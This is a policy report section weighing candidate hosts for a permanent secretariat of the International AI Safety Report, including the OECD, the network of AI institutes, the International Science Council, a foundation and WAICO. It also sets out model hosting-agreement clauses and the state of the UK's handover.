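The overlap in membership probably explains most of this decision. Twenty-two of the 28 countries already belonged to the OECD, so most governments had been sending officials to two sets of meetings on the same subject. The merged partnership had 44 member countries, only six from outside the OECD. GPAI also had little of its own. The OECD employed its secretariat, and two national governments paid for much of its research. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments gave the new task of assessing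 advanced AI to the British-led report rather than to GPAI.

A permanent assessment office at the OECD could be absorbed in the same way if it had the OECD's members and staff and no protected task of its own. Its reports might continue, but they would fall under the OECD's normal procedures, in which governments decide by consensus. The merger did make the OECD's work slightly more inclusive, because GPAI brought in India, Brazil and Senegal on an equal footing. Pouget and colleagues noted that the partnership might admit more countries, but China belonged to neither body.

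### The Financial Action Task Force at the OECD

The OECD already hosts the secretariat of a body with members outside the OECD, which suggests a way to meet the usual objection that it is a club of rich countries. That body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, and its staff have OECD contracts. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. It also checks whether countries meet the standards. Its 40 members include China, which joined in 2007, and India, which joined in 2010, neither of which belongs to the OECD. A Chinese official presided over the FATF from mid-2019 to mid-2020.

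The FATF has its own members and plenary, and its members pay for its budget. The OECD provides its offices, payroll and staff rules, but the FATF is not an OECD committee. China could therefore join the FATF without applying to the OECD or accepting the rest of the OECD's standards. Chile and Poland belong to the OECD but not to the FATF, so they have no vote on the FATF's decisions.

Both sides also had strong reasons to want China in the FATF. Countries with serious weaknesses in their controls can end up on its public lists, which make foreign banks wary of them, so China had an interest in helping to write the rules. The existing members gained too, because rules against money laundering do little good if one of the world's largest economies ignores them.

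The legal arrangement would carry over to AI quite easily. Governments could found an assessment body with its own members, mandate and budget, and pay the OECD to employ its staff. They would need at least one exception to the OECD's usual hiring rules, because it normally recruits nationals of its member countries and the secretariat should be able to hire Chinese staff.

Governments would have less reason to join an AI assessment body, because an assessment puts nobody on a list and a government that stays out loses little. The threat of a list may not be essential, though. The International Transport Forum, another separate body at the OECD, does research and brings transport ministers together. It has nearly 70 members, including China and India, and cannot penalise any of them. But the United States does not see transport as a contest with China, as it does AI.

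The FATF decides by consensus, and it admitted China in 2007, when relations between China and the United States were much better than they are now. If an AI body with the same rule began with OECD countries and invited China later, a single member could keep China out, so the United States and China would both have to be founders. Even then, politics could disrupt the body. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. It carried on working without Russia, but an AI assessment could hardly do so without China or the United States.

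The OECD's rating for inclusiveness would rise from mixed to strong if the secretariat had a membership separate from the OECD's that included China. Until China agrees to join, the rating remains mixed, as it was in 2024.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

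The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each pays for its own institute. The network does not seem to have its own secretariat or budget, and the coordinator appears to do a secretariat's work. AISI describes coordination as Britain's role "in 2026", so another country may take over. Choosing the network as host would therefore mean either creating a new office or asking one member to run the report, which is roughly what happens now.

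Its main joint product so far is a guide for organisations that test AI systems, which the members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, compare results fairly and find out the most a model can do. Individual institutes also published shorter papers. In its paper, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards.

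All of this advice is about producing evidence rather than assessing it, but the skills overlap. People who run such tests for a living are well placed to notice flaws in tests that no peer reviewer has checked, and no other candidate has this strength to the same degree.

#### Growing budgets in London and turmoil in Washington

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, that would pay for the 15-post secretariat for about 23 years, so Britain could afford to keep hosting the report.

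The institute is also moving closer to the rest of the government. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An adviser with technical knowledge is useful to ministers, but foreign governments may find it harder to see the institute as a neutral host. The October package also included a new biosecurity laboratory, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government that employs most of the report's secretariat will be accepting large gifts from two of the companies whose products the report covers.

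The American institute has had a much worse year. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The 15-post secretariat alone would cost two-thirds of that. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been standing in since.

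By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, a White House official told The Information, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs.

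Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Whichever side is right, a public report can use only evidence it can cite. The centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the results are of little use to the report if they stay inside the government.

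In June a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, though not necessarily to direct its work.

#### China's counterpart outside the network

China has never been a member of the network. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid for a place in international discussions. In July 2026 the association organised a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI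 Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

China takes part in the report that Britain hosts. It nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the original advisory panel, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*. Moving the report to the network could make it less inclusive than it is today. China and the other governments on the panel now all advise the same British host. If the network took over, its nine members besides Britain would gain a say in how the office was run, but China would not.

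The network's 2024 ratings need more revision than any other candidate's. Competence moves from uncertain to mixed, because it is now strong in London and doubtful in Washington. Independence falls from mixed to weak, because one of the two most important members has stopped publishing and answers informally to the White House. Robustness falls from strong to mixed, because one election changed what the American institute does, although the members have not quarrelled in public. Inclusiveness is still weak.

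The institutes could do more good as contributors than as hosts. They could lend specialists for individual chapters and pass on companies' data, while an organisation with a wider membership employed the secretariat. Even as contributors, they should not be the only source of test results. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a July 2026 forum generally wanted independent evaluation beyond the government institutes.

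### The International Science Council

The International Science Council, based in Paris, has more than 200 members, including national academies, research councils and international unions for single disciplines. The US National Academies belong to it, as does the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of Chinese scientific societies. The Council therefore passes even the strict version of the participation test, which requires both countries to belong to the host.

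Neither the Chinese nor the US government has a seat on the Council, so neither can veto its work, but both can still exert pressure through its members. The Communist Party leads the Chinese association, and the US National Academies depend heavily on federal contracts. A scientist from either country might refuse an invitation if accepting it could lose their institution money or the government's favour.

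Funding is the Council's main weakness. Members pay yearly dues, and grants from governments and foundations cover most of its projects. Its total income appears to be below €10 million a year, so a secretariat that costs $6.78 million could account for close to half of the enlarged organisation's budget. The Council and the secretariat would then depend on each other almost equally. If a large donor to the AI report threatened to leave, the Council's management would have a reason of its own to give way, because it would lose part of a host fee worth up to $780,000 a year. Limiting the fee to the actual cost of hosting would reduce this incentive.

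The Council has published some work on AI, including a framework that helps governments evaluate new digital technologies and a study of how national research systems are preparing for AI. A grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the study. Both are useful, but neither required a team to judge hundreds of recent technical papers against a yearly deadline. Pouget and colleagues rated the Council's competence as uncertain, and its AI publications give little reason to change that rating. Without new staff, the Council's competence would probably prove weak or mixed.

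#### What the Antarctic committee shows

The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, or SCAR, is the Council's best example of long-running scientific work among rival powers. One of the Council's predecessors set it up in 1958, and the United States and the Soviet Union took part from the start. China became a full member in 1986. SCAR now has 46 member countries, which fund it and send delegates to a meeting every two years. The delegates agree on the scientific programme and elect an executive committee of scientists. Countries with smaller research programmes can become associate members without a vote.

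SCAR also assesses evidence. In 2009 it published a large review of climate change in Antarctica, and it has since updated governments regularly at the yearly Antarctic Treaty meetings. An AI secretariat could also publish full reviews and shorter updates, but it would have to publish the full reviews far more often.

SCAR is weaker evidence for the Council as a host. It has its own members and dues, and its own secretariat of a handful of staff in Cambridge, England. The Council gives it scientific standing and a link to other disciplines, but does not run its daily business. SCAR therefore shows that a self-financing committee can do well under the Council's name, but it is still unknown whether the Council could employ and manage 15 people under a yearly deadline.

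SCAR has also been slow to influence policy. Pouget and colleagues point to the talks on protected areas in the Southern Ocean, which began in 2002 and were still going on in 2024 despite solid scientific findings. The main obstacle has been that governments must agree by consensus on where to restrict fishing, and Russia and China have blocked several proposals. But fewer ministers feel responsible at first for a report from a nongovernmental body, so an AI office at the Council would need an advisory panel of governments, like the one the International AI Safety Report already has.

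### A free-standing foundation

Founders who like none of these hosts could create a new organisation. The quickest form is a private foundation under national law, with a board that includes scientists and perhaps governments. Registering one takes months, whereas a treaty can take years.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria shows how quickly a new international organisation can be set up. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for such a fund in April 2001, and its board first met in January 2002. It was a Swiss foundation, but the World Health Organization provided its administrative services until the end of 2008, so it could start work before building its own administration. An AI office should not expect quite the same urgency, because governments had promised the fund very large sums and millions of people were dying.

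A foundation would not cost much more to run than a hosted office. It would avoid the host fee of $780,000 but might need four more people for payroll, finance, computing and legal work. At $220,000 each, they would cost $880,000, and audits and insurance might add $120,000, bringing the total to $1 million, or $220,000 more than the fee. Starting up would cost more. If half of the 15 posts had to be filled a year before the first reporting cycle, the salaries alone would come to $1.65 million.

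The lack of legal protection is a bigger problem. An ordinary foundation has no immunity, so a company could sue it over a finding or ask a court to order the release of its files. Switzerland later granted the Global Fund privileges similar to those of an international organisation, but it did not have to. A foundation would also have no member states obliged to pay contributions, which makes the rules on reserves and donor caps even more important.

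The United States and China could probably both tolerate a foundation in a country that neither distrusts. Whether they would also use its reports would depend largely on its donors. If American foundations with ties to AI companies provided most of the money, China would have an obvious reason to object, and so would many readers elsewhere.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A treaty organisation would have the firmest legal basis, and the one China recently proposed took about a year to go from proposal to signing. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

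Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation operating, according to Xinhua. Sixteen months is fast for a new intergovernmental organisation, especially one with dozens of members. But WAICO had a powerful sponsor willing to provide the headquarters, and it did not have to get the United States and China to agree. A treaty on AI assessment that needed both countries would take much longer.

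WAICO has funding rules that a scientific office could use. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its members owe annual contributions, and a country that leaves must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. The IPCC has no such protection against a donor that stops paying. However, Magliveras doubts that WAICO's future is secure unless its membership grows substantially.

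The Chinese spokesman said the AI cooperation organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Many governments want this help, and UN Secretary-General Guterres told the same audience that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the organisation's purpose differs from that of an assessment body, and capacity-building does not require independent scientists who may embarrass a member.

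WAICO's structure would not protect the scientists either. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council could presumably stop a report on a Chinese model unless the scientists had a separate right to publish. The United States has not joined WAICO, and an American administration seems very unlikely to accept findings from a secretariat in Shanghai.

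This rules out WAICO as host, but its Council can admit observers, and an assessment office could apply to present its reports there, as it should at the OECD and the UN. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement only weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains. If the United States forces Kazakhstan to choose between them, other governments may conclude that they cannot support an AI body that includes both the United States and China.

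### Comparing time, cost and acceptability

The revised ratings narrow the field. The points are the same as before, with *U* for the Council's unknown competence.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, ordinary programme | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 9 |
| OECD, separate body that includes China | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | 10 |
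| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong | 8 + *U* |
| Network of institutes | Mixed | Weak | Mixed | Weak | 6 |

A separate body at the OECD would remove the Council's lead on inclusiveness and leave only its lead on independence, which is worth one point. If competence again has a weight of *w*, the OECD scores 3*w* + 7 and the Council *Uw* + 8, so the OECD wins when

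**(3 − *U*)*w* > 1**

For an ordinary OECD programme, the figure on the right was 2. If the Council's competence is mixed, the two options tie when all criteria are weighted equally, and the OECD wins if competence has more weight than the other criteria. This result depends entirely on China joining on equal terms. Without China, the OECD's score returns to 9 points and it may fail the participation test.

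A new foundation has no record to rate, but the founders can still compare it with the other possible hosts on speed, cost and politics. The times below are rough estimates that include twelve months to produce a report, about six months to hire staff if the host has none, and any time the founders first need to negotiate or raise money.

| Host | Time to first report | Cost compared with a 13 per cent host fee | Washington | Beijing |
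|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, separate body | 2 to 2½ years | Similar | Already a member of the OECD; may object to China as a founder | Possible if it is a founder |
| International Science Council | About 2 years | Perhaps lower, but donors must cover everything | Has no seat to give up | Likely to accept |
| Network of institutes | About 1 year | Lower if Britain keeps paying | Already a member, but wants to promote its own interests | Unlikely to accept |
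| New foundation | 2 to 2½ years | About $220,000 a year more, plus start-up costs | Depends on donors and location | Depends on donors and location |
| New treaty organisation | 4 years or more | Probably the highest | Unlikely to ratify | Possible |
| WAICO | Unclear, as it is not yet working | Unknown | Would reject it | Would welcome it |

The network is the fastest option because its British member already has the staff, but for the same reason it would change the present arrangement least. Most of the other hosts would need about two years, and the present secretariat would have to keep working in the meantime. Moving some of its staff to the new host could shorten the wait by several months.

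Acceptability is harder to estimate than time or money, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has said publicly which of these hosts it would accept. American officials have objected to UN control over AI and to the influence of authoritarian governments. An OECD body with China as a founder would avoid the first objection but not the second. A body under the Science Council might avoid both, since governments would only advise it, but it would be weaker than the OECD body at first.

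The founders could also combine the two. A committee with its own members and budget could belong to the Council, as SCAR does, and pay the OECD or another experienced organisation to handle its contracts and payroll, as the Global Fund paid the World Health Organization. The scientists would then answer to a body that no government runs, and the office would not have to learn administration during its first reporting year. The main drawback is that two organisations would each have some authority over the same 15 people, so the founders would have to settle in advance which organisation could dismiss the head.

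## Drafting the hosting agreement

Secretariat staff who work for the assessment body but are employed by its host will sometimes get conflicting instructions. For example, the scientists may want to publish a report when the host's lawyers want to wait another month. In a hosting agreement, the two sides settle in advance who decides such matters, who pays for what and how the arrangement can end.

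The IPCC's arrangement shows what staff face when reporting lines are unclear. In a review of its own secretariat, the IPCC (2009) described a Secretary who worked under WMO's supervision but reported to WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the IPCC's chair. The Deputy Secretary worked under the Secretary but reported to UNEP, and sometimes had to do other work for it. UNEP had left the deputy's post empty for long periods. In practice, most reporting was informal, between the Secretary and the chair, so much depended on how well the two got on.

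### Three hosted secretariats

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a clearer arrangement. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions to coordinate financial rules. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosts it. In a report to the G20, the FSB (2012) decided for the time being not to become a treaty organisation. It chose instead to become an association under Swiss law and to have a service agreement with the BIS.

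| | IPCC at WMO, Geneva | IPBES under UNEP, Bonn | FSB at the BIS, Basel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 1989 memorandum between WMO and UNEP | 2013 decision of the IPBES plenary | 2013 agreement between the FSB and the BIS |
| Own legal personality | Apparently none | Apparently none | Yes |
| Main employer | WMO | UNEP | BIS |
| Who chooses the head | WMO, with input from the chair | UNEP | FSB plenary, on the chair's proposal |
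| Money | Trust fund under WMO's rules | Trust fund under the administering institution's rules | The BIS pays nearly all costs; the FSB holds no assets |
| External auditor | WMO's | Appointed under the administering institution's rules | Chosen by the FSB plenary |
| Notice | Six months to end the trust fund | Six months to end the trust fund | At least one year before a five-year term ends |

Of the FSB, the IPCC and IPBES, only the FSB signed its own hosting agreement. The IPCC (2023) still defines its secretariat as the one established by the 1989 memorandum between WMO and UNEP, to which the IPCC is not a party. If WMO broke the memorandum, UNEP could object on the IPCC's behalf, but the IPCC would have no contract to enforce. IPBES relies on a decision in which its plenary asked UNEP to provide a secretariat accountable only to the plenary on policy and programme matters. That principle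 is good, but it leaves open which matters count as policy and which as administration.

### Weak and strong wordings

The wordings below are illustrative. Founders should negotiate them before they announce a winner, while other candidates are still available. For the Climate Technology Centre, governments negotiated the terms only after ranking UNEP's bid top, but the UNFCCC's *Report on the discussions on key elements of the potential host agreement* (2012) included a draft memorandum that they saw before deciding.

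| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | "The host acts for the office." | "The assessment body is a party to this agreement and can enforce it." | Only the host can sign contracts or bring a claim |
| Immunities | "The host's immunities apply where appropriate." | "They cover staff and scientists for what they write and say in this work. The host shall assert them." | A company can sue an author at home |
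| Staff | "Staff follow the host's instructions." | "The host's rules cover pay and conduct. On the assessment, staff answer only to the head." | The host can reassign an officer mid-report |
| Head | "The host appoints the head after consulting the chair." | "The host appoints from the scientists' shortlist. Three scientists write the yearly appraisal." | The head has to please the host |
| Money and fee | "The host manages the fund and recovers its costs." | "The fund belongs to the assessment body. The host pays budgeted bills within ten days, for a fee fixed for five years." | The host can raise its charges or hold up payments |
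| Procurement | "The host's purchasing rules apply." | "The head can approve contracts up to $50,000. The host decides on larger ones within 15 working days." | Small purchases take months |
| Data security | "The host's usual policy applies." | "Drafts and comments stay on a separate system, which the host's staff may open only with the head's written permission." | The host's technicians can read drafts |
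| Publication | "Reports appear in consultation with the host." | "The scientists own the reports, set the date and need no consent." | The host may own the text and delay it |
| Audit | "The host's auditor covers the fund." | "The assessment body chooses an auditor, who can examine the host's charges." | Nobody independent checks the fee |
| Disputes | "The parties shall settle disputes amicably." | "Arbitrators decide within 60 days. Publication continues meanwhile." | The side that controls the payroll wins |
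| Duration | "Either side may leave on six months' notice." | "Five years, renewed automatically unless either side gives a year's notice before the end." | The host can leave mid-report |
| Exit | "The parties shall agree on a handover." | "The files, web address and reserve move with the office. Services continue until the current report is out." | The office starts again with nothing |

### Legal standing and immunity

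Even a small secretariat needs many contracts. Between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, the IPCC secretariat prepared, negotiated or concluded 39 legal agreements, from meeting venues to software, according to its progress report, IPCC (2026). If the host must sign every such agreement, it can slow the secretariat's work without changing any draft assessment.

Legal personality also makes an office easier to sue. The FSB gets its immunities by operating under the BIS's headquarters agreement with Switzerland. The BIS has promised only "reasonable efforts" to support the FSB if someone sues over the FSB's ordinary work (FSB, 2026). The FSB considers a large loss unlikely because it has no assets for a claimant to take. A permanent AI office would have such assets, with $5.09 million in its reserve and closing fund once both were full, so the host should hold the money in a separate fund covered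 by the host's immunity.

The scientists also need protection, because most of them will not be the host's employees. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, criticised Malaysian courts' handling of business cases in a 1995 magazine interview. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his UN mission. The UN Secretary-General had supported him throughout. An author criticising an AI company would need the same support from the host, so the clause should require the host to assert immunity, not just allow it to.

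### Staff and the head

The BIS employs most of the FSB's staff, on its own terms and salary scale, but does not direct their work. The FSB employs nobody directly. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the plenary appoints the Secretary General for a renewable five-year term, and the Secretary General selects the staff and follows the chair's instructions.

The IPCC has much less control. In a governance decision, the IPCC (2012) asked its chair to keep giving "input" on the recruitment, job plans and appraisals of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, but only through WMO's and UNEP's own procedures. Two years earlier, the InterAcademy Council had found that the Secretary had less autonomy than executive directors elsewhere.

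The FSB's protection also has gaps. Its charter states that staff "should owe their duty entirely to the FSB", but a later article says the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The association's articles (FSB, 2025) are legally binding and use "shall" instead of "should", but they apply the duty only to the Secretary General. Most other staff are on secondment from member authorities, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, and probably expect to return to them. An AI office should put the duty into every employment contract, including those of seconded staff.

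### Money and purchases

A clause that forbids administrative charges can still let the host recover other costs. The IPCC's financial procedures (IPCC, 2011) bar WMO from imposing "administrative support charges" on spending from the trust fund. But the same paragraph lets WMO recover incremental costs, meaning the extra costs that the IPCC causes, in an amount agreed between WMO and UNEP. IPCC member governments adopt the budget by consensus, but the procedures give them no part in agreeing that amount. A strong clause would state the fee and the services it covers, and require the assessment body's consent to any increase.

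The IPCC's procedures let the Secretary move up to 20 per cent of a budget line elsewhere and, after consulting the executive committee, cut spending if income falls short. An AI office needs at least as much flexibility, because an incident can force it to write an unplanned update.

Slow purchasing can do as much damage as a high fee. In May 2025 the IPCC secretariat invited bids, under WMO's rules, to plan its future staffing. WMO awarded the contract in January 2026, so the selection took longer than the six months planned for the work. Filling a mid-level post also took from May to January.

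The rules also affect meetings. WMO requires travel requests 21 days in advance, and its new software requires a supplier profile for most of the travellers the IPCC funds, which takes about two weeks to create. Anyone without a profile must therefore be invited at least 35 days before travelling. Under such rules, an AI office could not bring new experts together in person for an update it wanted to publish within 30 days. The agreement should let the head book urgent travel directly and complete the paperwork afterwards.

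### Data and publication

Companies' raw data should stay with a trusted intermediary, but the secretariat will still hold unpublished drafts, reviewers' comments and declarations of interest. If these are on the host's ordinary network, the host's technicians can probably open them. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) defines the institute's records to include discs and tapes with data "belonging to, or held by" the institute. Similar wording could protect material that the secretariat keeps for someone else.

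The FSB publishes under its own copyright and runs its own website, although the BIS employs most of the people who do the work. The hosting agreement should give an AI office the same rights. The office should also register the web address in the assessment body's name, because a host that owns the address could redirect readers after a separation.

### Audit, disputes and exit

WMO's Executive Council appoints the IPCC's external auditor, who must head a member state's national audit office. The IPCC is then asked to accept the choice. The IPCC can request special examinations, so it could ask the auditor to check WMO's fee. The FSB chooses its own auditor and paid CHF 23,000 for the latest audit. The FSB has no assets or liabilities to check, so an AI office with a reserve would pay more, but it could still afford an independent audit.

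Arbitration matters because a host with immunity can usually keep a dispute out of national courts. Arbitrators also need to know the agreement's purpose. The British agreement with the forest institute provides that it should be interpreted in light of its main aim, which is to let the institute do its job "fully and efficiently". An AI agreement could name the timely publication of independent assessments as its aim, to help arbitrators resolve conflicts the drafters had not foreseen.

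WMO and UNEP must give governments six months' notice before ending the IPCC's trust fund, and IPBES has the same notice period. In both cases, the plenary then decides how to distribute any remaining funds, in consultation with the administering institutions. Six months would be too short for a yearly AI report, because a host could give notice in March and leave before a December release.

The FSB has more security because its current agreement runs to January 2028 and renews for another five years unless either side gives notice by January 2027. But the BIS and its free offices would be hard to replace. In the year to March 2026, the BIS provided CHF 14.9 million of the FSB's CHF 15.2 million in recorded contributions, or 98 per cent. If the BIS gave notice, the FSB would have no savings to draw on. An AI office should copy the FSB's notice period but keep its own reserve.

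### Choosing the host country

The secretariat need not be in the country where its host organisation has its headquarters. The BIS is based in Basel, but it opened an Innovation Hub office in the United Kingdom under a separate *Host Country Agreement* with the British government. The secretariat's founders could therefore choose a suitable host organisation and locate the secretariat in another country that offers better terms.

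**Visas.** Experts from rival states must be able to attend meetings, but a host country's promise to admit them may not be enough. Under its 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must not impede the travel of people the UN invites to its New York headquarters. In 1988 it still refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An AI office should ask for a decision on every visa within 15 working days, whatever the expert's nationality, and reserve the right to move a meeting at the host country's expense if it refuses a visa. Helping participants with travel and visas also takes considerable work. The IPCC secretariat did so for 251 of the 700 participants in a meeting of authors in Paris in December 2025.

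**Tax.** Switzerland exempts the salaries of BIS employees from income tax, but the United States taxes its citizens and green card holders wherever they work. The BIS reimburses them for this tax so that their colleagues do not earn more for the same job, and the cost counts as an FSB expense. It rose in one year from CHF 453,000 to CHF 1.6 million, which was more than a tenth of the FSB's total expenses. An AI office will want American staff, so it needs to budget for these reimbursements even if the host country charges no tax.

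**Premises and host-country funding.** Germany houses the IPBES secretariat on the UN's campus in Bonn and has also given it roughly €1 million a year. A similar gift to an AI office with a budget of $6.78 million could come close to the 20 per cent cap on any single funder. The founders should value free offices at market rent and count that value towards the cap.

#### Bonn and the chemicals panel

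Governments chose the city first for the IPBES secretariat. France, Germany, India, Kenya and South Korea offered to host it, and Bonn won the vote in Panama City in April 2012. Bonn already housed the secretariats of the UN conventions on climate change and desertification, so a small new office could share their services. However, when governments vote without published criteria, a country's diplomacy can count as much as its offer.

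Governments asked UNEP to provide the secretariat only in January 2013, nine months after they had picked the city. UNEP has its headquarters in Nairobi, in one of the countries that had just lost the bid to host the secretariat, so it had to manage staff on another continent. The choice has worked tolerably well, but it would have been more sensible to ask candidate organisations where they could run an office before choosing the city.

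In June 2025 governments meeting in Uruguay created a science panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, as a counterpart to the IPCC and IPBES, but postponed choosing its permanent secretariat and seat. The delay gives the new panel's members a say in both choices, but it also gives an advantage to whichever organisation runs the office in the meantime, because it already has the files and the staff. The founders of an AI secretariat should set minimum terms on visas, tax and premises, rule out any country that does not meet them, and only then let governments vote.

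### When the host orders a delay

Suppose an intergovernmental organisation hosts the AI office, and one member pays a fifth of the host's budget. Halfway through the five-year agreement, the scientists sign off a report finding that this member's government hid test results showing a serious flaw in a widely used model. Ten days before release, the host's director orders the head of the secretariat to hold the report for three months of "further consultation".

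Under the weak publication clause, the director has a plausible case for delaying the report, because nobody has defined when consultation ends. Under the strong clause, the host has no right to delay it, but may still have a legitimate worry, for instance that one passage would help an attacker. The agreement could let the host request a pause of up to five working days for a specific security or legal risk. The chair would decide, and the request would appear in the published log.

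The director might then put pressure on the head. If staff must follow the host's instructions, the head could commit misconduct by refusing. Under the strong clauses, the head answers to the scientists on the assessment, and the host cannot dismiss the head unless two-thirds of them agree. The director could still make the head's working life unpleasant, which is one reason to have three scientists write the head's appraisal.

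The host could also obstruct the release by leaving the translators' bill unpaid or closing the website for maintenance. The ten-day payment rule applies to the bill, and the chair can post the final file elsewhere if the site is down. If the flawed model's developer threatens to sue the authors, the host must assert their immunity.

Arbitrators who have 60 days to decide cannot rule before a release that is ten days away, so the outcome depends on whether the report can be published while they deliberate. If the agreement doesn't cover this, publication waits and the host gets most of the delay it wanted without proving anything. If the agreement lets publication continue, the report is already public by the time the host has to persuade the arbitrators that it was wronged.

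The IPCC and the FSB would handle this conflict differently. WMO supervises the IPCC's Secretary, so an order to delay would put the Secretary in a difficult position. But the embarrassed government would hardly need WMO's help, since it could object to the summary during approval. The BIS has no evident right as host to give the FSB's Secretary General such an order, but it is also an FSB member and could object in the plenary, which adopts reports by consensus. The United States could object there too, since three of its authorities are members. An AI office should therefore adopt the FSB's hosting terms but not its consensus rule, and should give the host no vote on reports.

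Even under the strong agreement, the large member could threaten to cut the host's budget, and the host could decide that the office is not worth the trouble. But the host could not withdraw until the five-year term ended. With half the term left, the scientists would have time to publish two more yearly reports and look for another host.

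## Handing over from the UK and dividing the work between two reports

Any new host for the specialist report would have to take it over from Britain. When the first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, the British government committed to providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" (notes to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*). The government expected talks under the Global Digital Compact and in the network of AI safety institutes to inform the choice, but it set no deadline and put nobody in charge of the search.

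### Where the succession stands

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have announced a new host for the secretariat. The last published staff list, in the February 2026 report, has nine people in London and five in Quebec. On 17 March a minister told the House of Lords that Britain "is secretariat" to the report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and there seems to be no later official confirmation.

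The ministry behind the undertaking no longer exists. In July 2026 the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned that moving the department's responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. The effect on the report could be milder, because Kanishka Narayan, who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, is still the minister for AI and now sits in the cabinet. Even so, when the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, the foot of the web page still placed the institute in the old department.

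It is also unclear whether Britain has commissioned a third edition. Bengio pledged continued support for such reports at a discussion on 20 February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). If a third edition followed the second's timetable, writing would have started in July for release in February 2027. It may have started without an announcement, but reviewers and summit organisers need to know about the report to plan for it.

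None of the likely hosts seems to have made a public offer. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, published on the OECD's AI website, named the OECD as a candidate but contained no offer. Governments may have approached hosts privately.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be a good opportunity to raise the handover. Narayan (2026) said in a London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that AI would be a central focus of the presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its London summit of April 2009, also chaired by Britain, set a precedent. Leaders there turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a stronger mandate and more members, including China. The secretariat stayed at the BIS in Basel under the same secretary general. An AI handover would be harder because the host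 would change too.

### The plan for two reports

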